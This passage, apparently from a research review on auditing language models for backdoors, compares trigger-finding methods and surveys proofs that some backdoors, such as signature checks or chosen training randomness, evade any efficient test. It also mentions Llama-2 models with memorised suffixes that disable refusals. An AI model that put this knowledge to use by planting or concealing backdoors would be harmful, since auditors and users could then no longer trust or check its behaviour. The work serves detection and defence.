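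These prompts don't activate the backdoor, but they give the auditor a subject to investigate. An embedding search could use that subject, for instance by starting from the embedding of "deploy" and limiting the distance from it. This limit makes more sense here than in a search with no leads.

For the model with the federal-job condition, the method ranked groups related to each half of the trigger fairly high. "Discussing education policy" scored 3.1 standard deviations above average, and "claiming civil rights lawyer role" scored 3.0. Haselhorst and colleagues say this recovers both halves. But if 518 scores followed a normal distribution, the highest would be about 3 by chance, so an auditor who didn't know the trigger couldn't confidently pick out these two. Still, the ranking as a whole placed related groups higher than a random ranking would.

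When the trigger is an arbitrary string, the method may reveal the hidden behaviour rather than the trigger. On two Llama-2 models with memorised suffixes that turn off refusals, the highest-scoring groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and similar harms. This could give an embedding search the target it needs. However, the test used a separately trained chat model as the reference, and any two such models will differ somewhat in what they refuse.

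The results depend heavily on the choice of reference model and prompts. For two Qwen backdoors, using a Llama reference instead of a Qwen one reduced the scores of triggered prompts from 10.4 and 7.7 standard deviations to 3.0 and 4.0. A language model wrote most of the prompt groups without knowing the triggers, but the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand. A general collection might contain fewer prompts close enough to a trigger to be useful. The method ranks the groups for every model, clean or not, and the paper doesn't set a threshold for calling a model backdoored, so there is no false-positive rate to compare with the scanner's.

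### What each method needs

| Method | Main requirements | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | Gradients, a target, the trigger's approximate length and place | Vectors that reach the target |
| Memory scanner | Memorised poisoned examples, a recurring string, a test for the behaviour | Strings that change the output |
| Activation matching | A clean reference, a fine-tuning run, prompts close to the trigger | Prompts on which the models differ |

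Embedding search can run on a model that has memorised none of its poisoned examples, and it doesn't need a prompt close to the trigger. It can also run without a clean model, although a success is then much harder to interpret. This makes it most useful when the auditor already suspects a particular behaviour and the trigger is a short string with no related prompts. The other two methods are better starting points when the auditor has no particular behaviour in mind.

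### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Some backdoors can't be found by any method in a reasonable time. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proved this for classifiers under standard cryptographic assumptions. In one construction, which works for any classifier, the backdoor checks for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that others can verify. For example, an attacker could get a loan application approved by hiding the signature in tiny changes to it. Someone who can only submit inputs can't feasibly find even one on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ.

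That guarantee doesn't cover a searcher who holds the weights, because the signature check might be visible in them. But a searcher who discovers the backdoor might still be unable to produce a trigger, just as knowing how to verify an ordinary signature doesn't help anyone forge one. Free vectors might get around the check if it assumes ordinary inputs, but they would then reveal the behaviour without giving the searcher a valid trigger.

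Goldwasser and colleagues' other main construction is undetectable even to someone who has the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the normal training algorithm but replaces its random numbers with specially chosen ones that look random. Telling the resulting model apart from a clean one would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be intractable. Any efficient search must therefore succeed almost equally often on backdoored and clean models, so a successful search is no evidence of a backdoor. The proof covers only two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer of random units, so it doesn't show that attackers can do the same to a transformer.

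*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) analyses when defence is possible if the attacker's strategy has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. With unlimited computing power, defence is exactly as hard as learning an unknown function from examples. With realistic limits on computation, defence is strictly easier than learning, but it is impossible for classes of functions rich enough to support obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that reading its code barely helps anyone understand it. A defender who has the model's weights still faces this limit. Large neural networks may well be rich enough, but that doesn't mean ordinary training produces obfuscated backdoors. The results showing that defence is possible don't apply directly to real attackers either, because they choose their triggers rather than drawing them at random.

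Kaneko proves a more encouraging result for backdoors that come from poisoned data, which are most of the language-model backdoors in this literature. Suppose the rule $V$ influences training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. If training on $m$ labelled examples installs the backdoor, a defender with $m$ similar examples can run the same training and get a model that follows nearly the same rule. An attacker therefore can't use poisoned labels to install a rule that is too hard to learn, such as a signature check. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker and the defender both succeeded as the number of examples grew when the secret was a single position in the input, and both stayed at chance when the secret made the rule cryptographically hard to learn.

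This theorem does not cover attackers who write the weights directly or control the randomness of training. Attackers can also design backdoors to resist gradient search.

Even for poisoned data, Kaneko's theorem is less useful for finding triggers than it appears, because it requires labelled examples of inputs that activate the backdoor, and finding the first one is usually the problem the defender is trying to solve. If the hidden behaviour is easy to recognise, an auditor who has the suspect model can already check whether a given input satisfies the rule by running the model on it. Kaneko treats obtaining representative trigger examples as a separate question and acknowledges that an attacker can make it hard by keeping them rare.
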